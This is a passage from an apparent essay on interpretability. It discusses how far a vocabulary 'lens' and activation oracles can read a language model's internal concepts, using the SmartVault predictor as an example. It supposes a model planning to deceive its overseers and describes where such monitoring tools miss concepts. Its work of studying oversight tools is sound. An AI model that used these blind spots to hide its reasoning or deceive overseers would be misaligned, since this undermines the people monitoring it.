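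Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the representations that the lens picks out. The model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So if a language model planned to deceive its overseers, a plan that took several steps of reasoning would probably pass through representations that the lens can read.

Most of what the model represents lies outside this set, however. Some of it is probably bookkeeping that nobody would want to know about, such as line length, but the result does not show that all of it is. The basic lens finds only concepts that match a single vocabulary token, and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. If a model had a concept for the pattern in the guards, the lens might show nothing, or it might show the nearest available words, such as "quiet" and "tired". A reader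 would then conclude that the guards needed more sleep. An activation oracle could answer in whole sentences, but it was trained on questions that people already knew how to ask.

The SmartVault's predictor is even less like these models, because it outputs video and has no vocabulary to score. Its forecasts may also resemble the automatic processing that the suppression left intact more than the reasoning it impaired.

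People may be able to learn a representation that a model can't put into words. AlphaZero has no words, and the grandmasters still seem to have learned something from its examples. The owner could try the same with the guards by showing them recordings in which the predictor's variable is high and others in which it is low, then asking them to sort new recordings. If the guards sorted these correctly, they would have learned a concept that the lens would have missed. They would still have to decide whether what they had learned to see was a loss.
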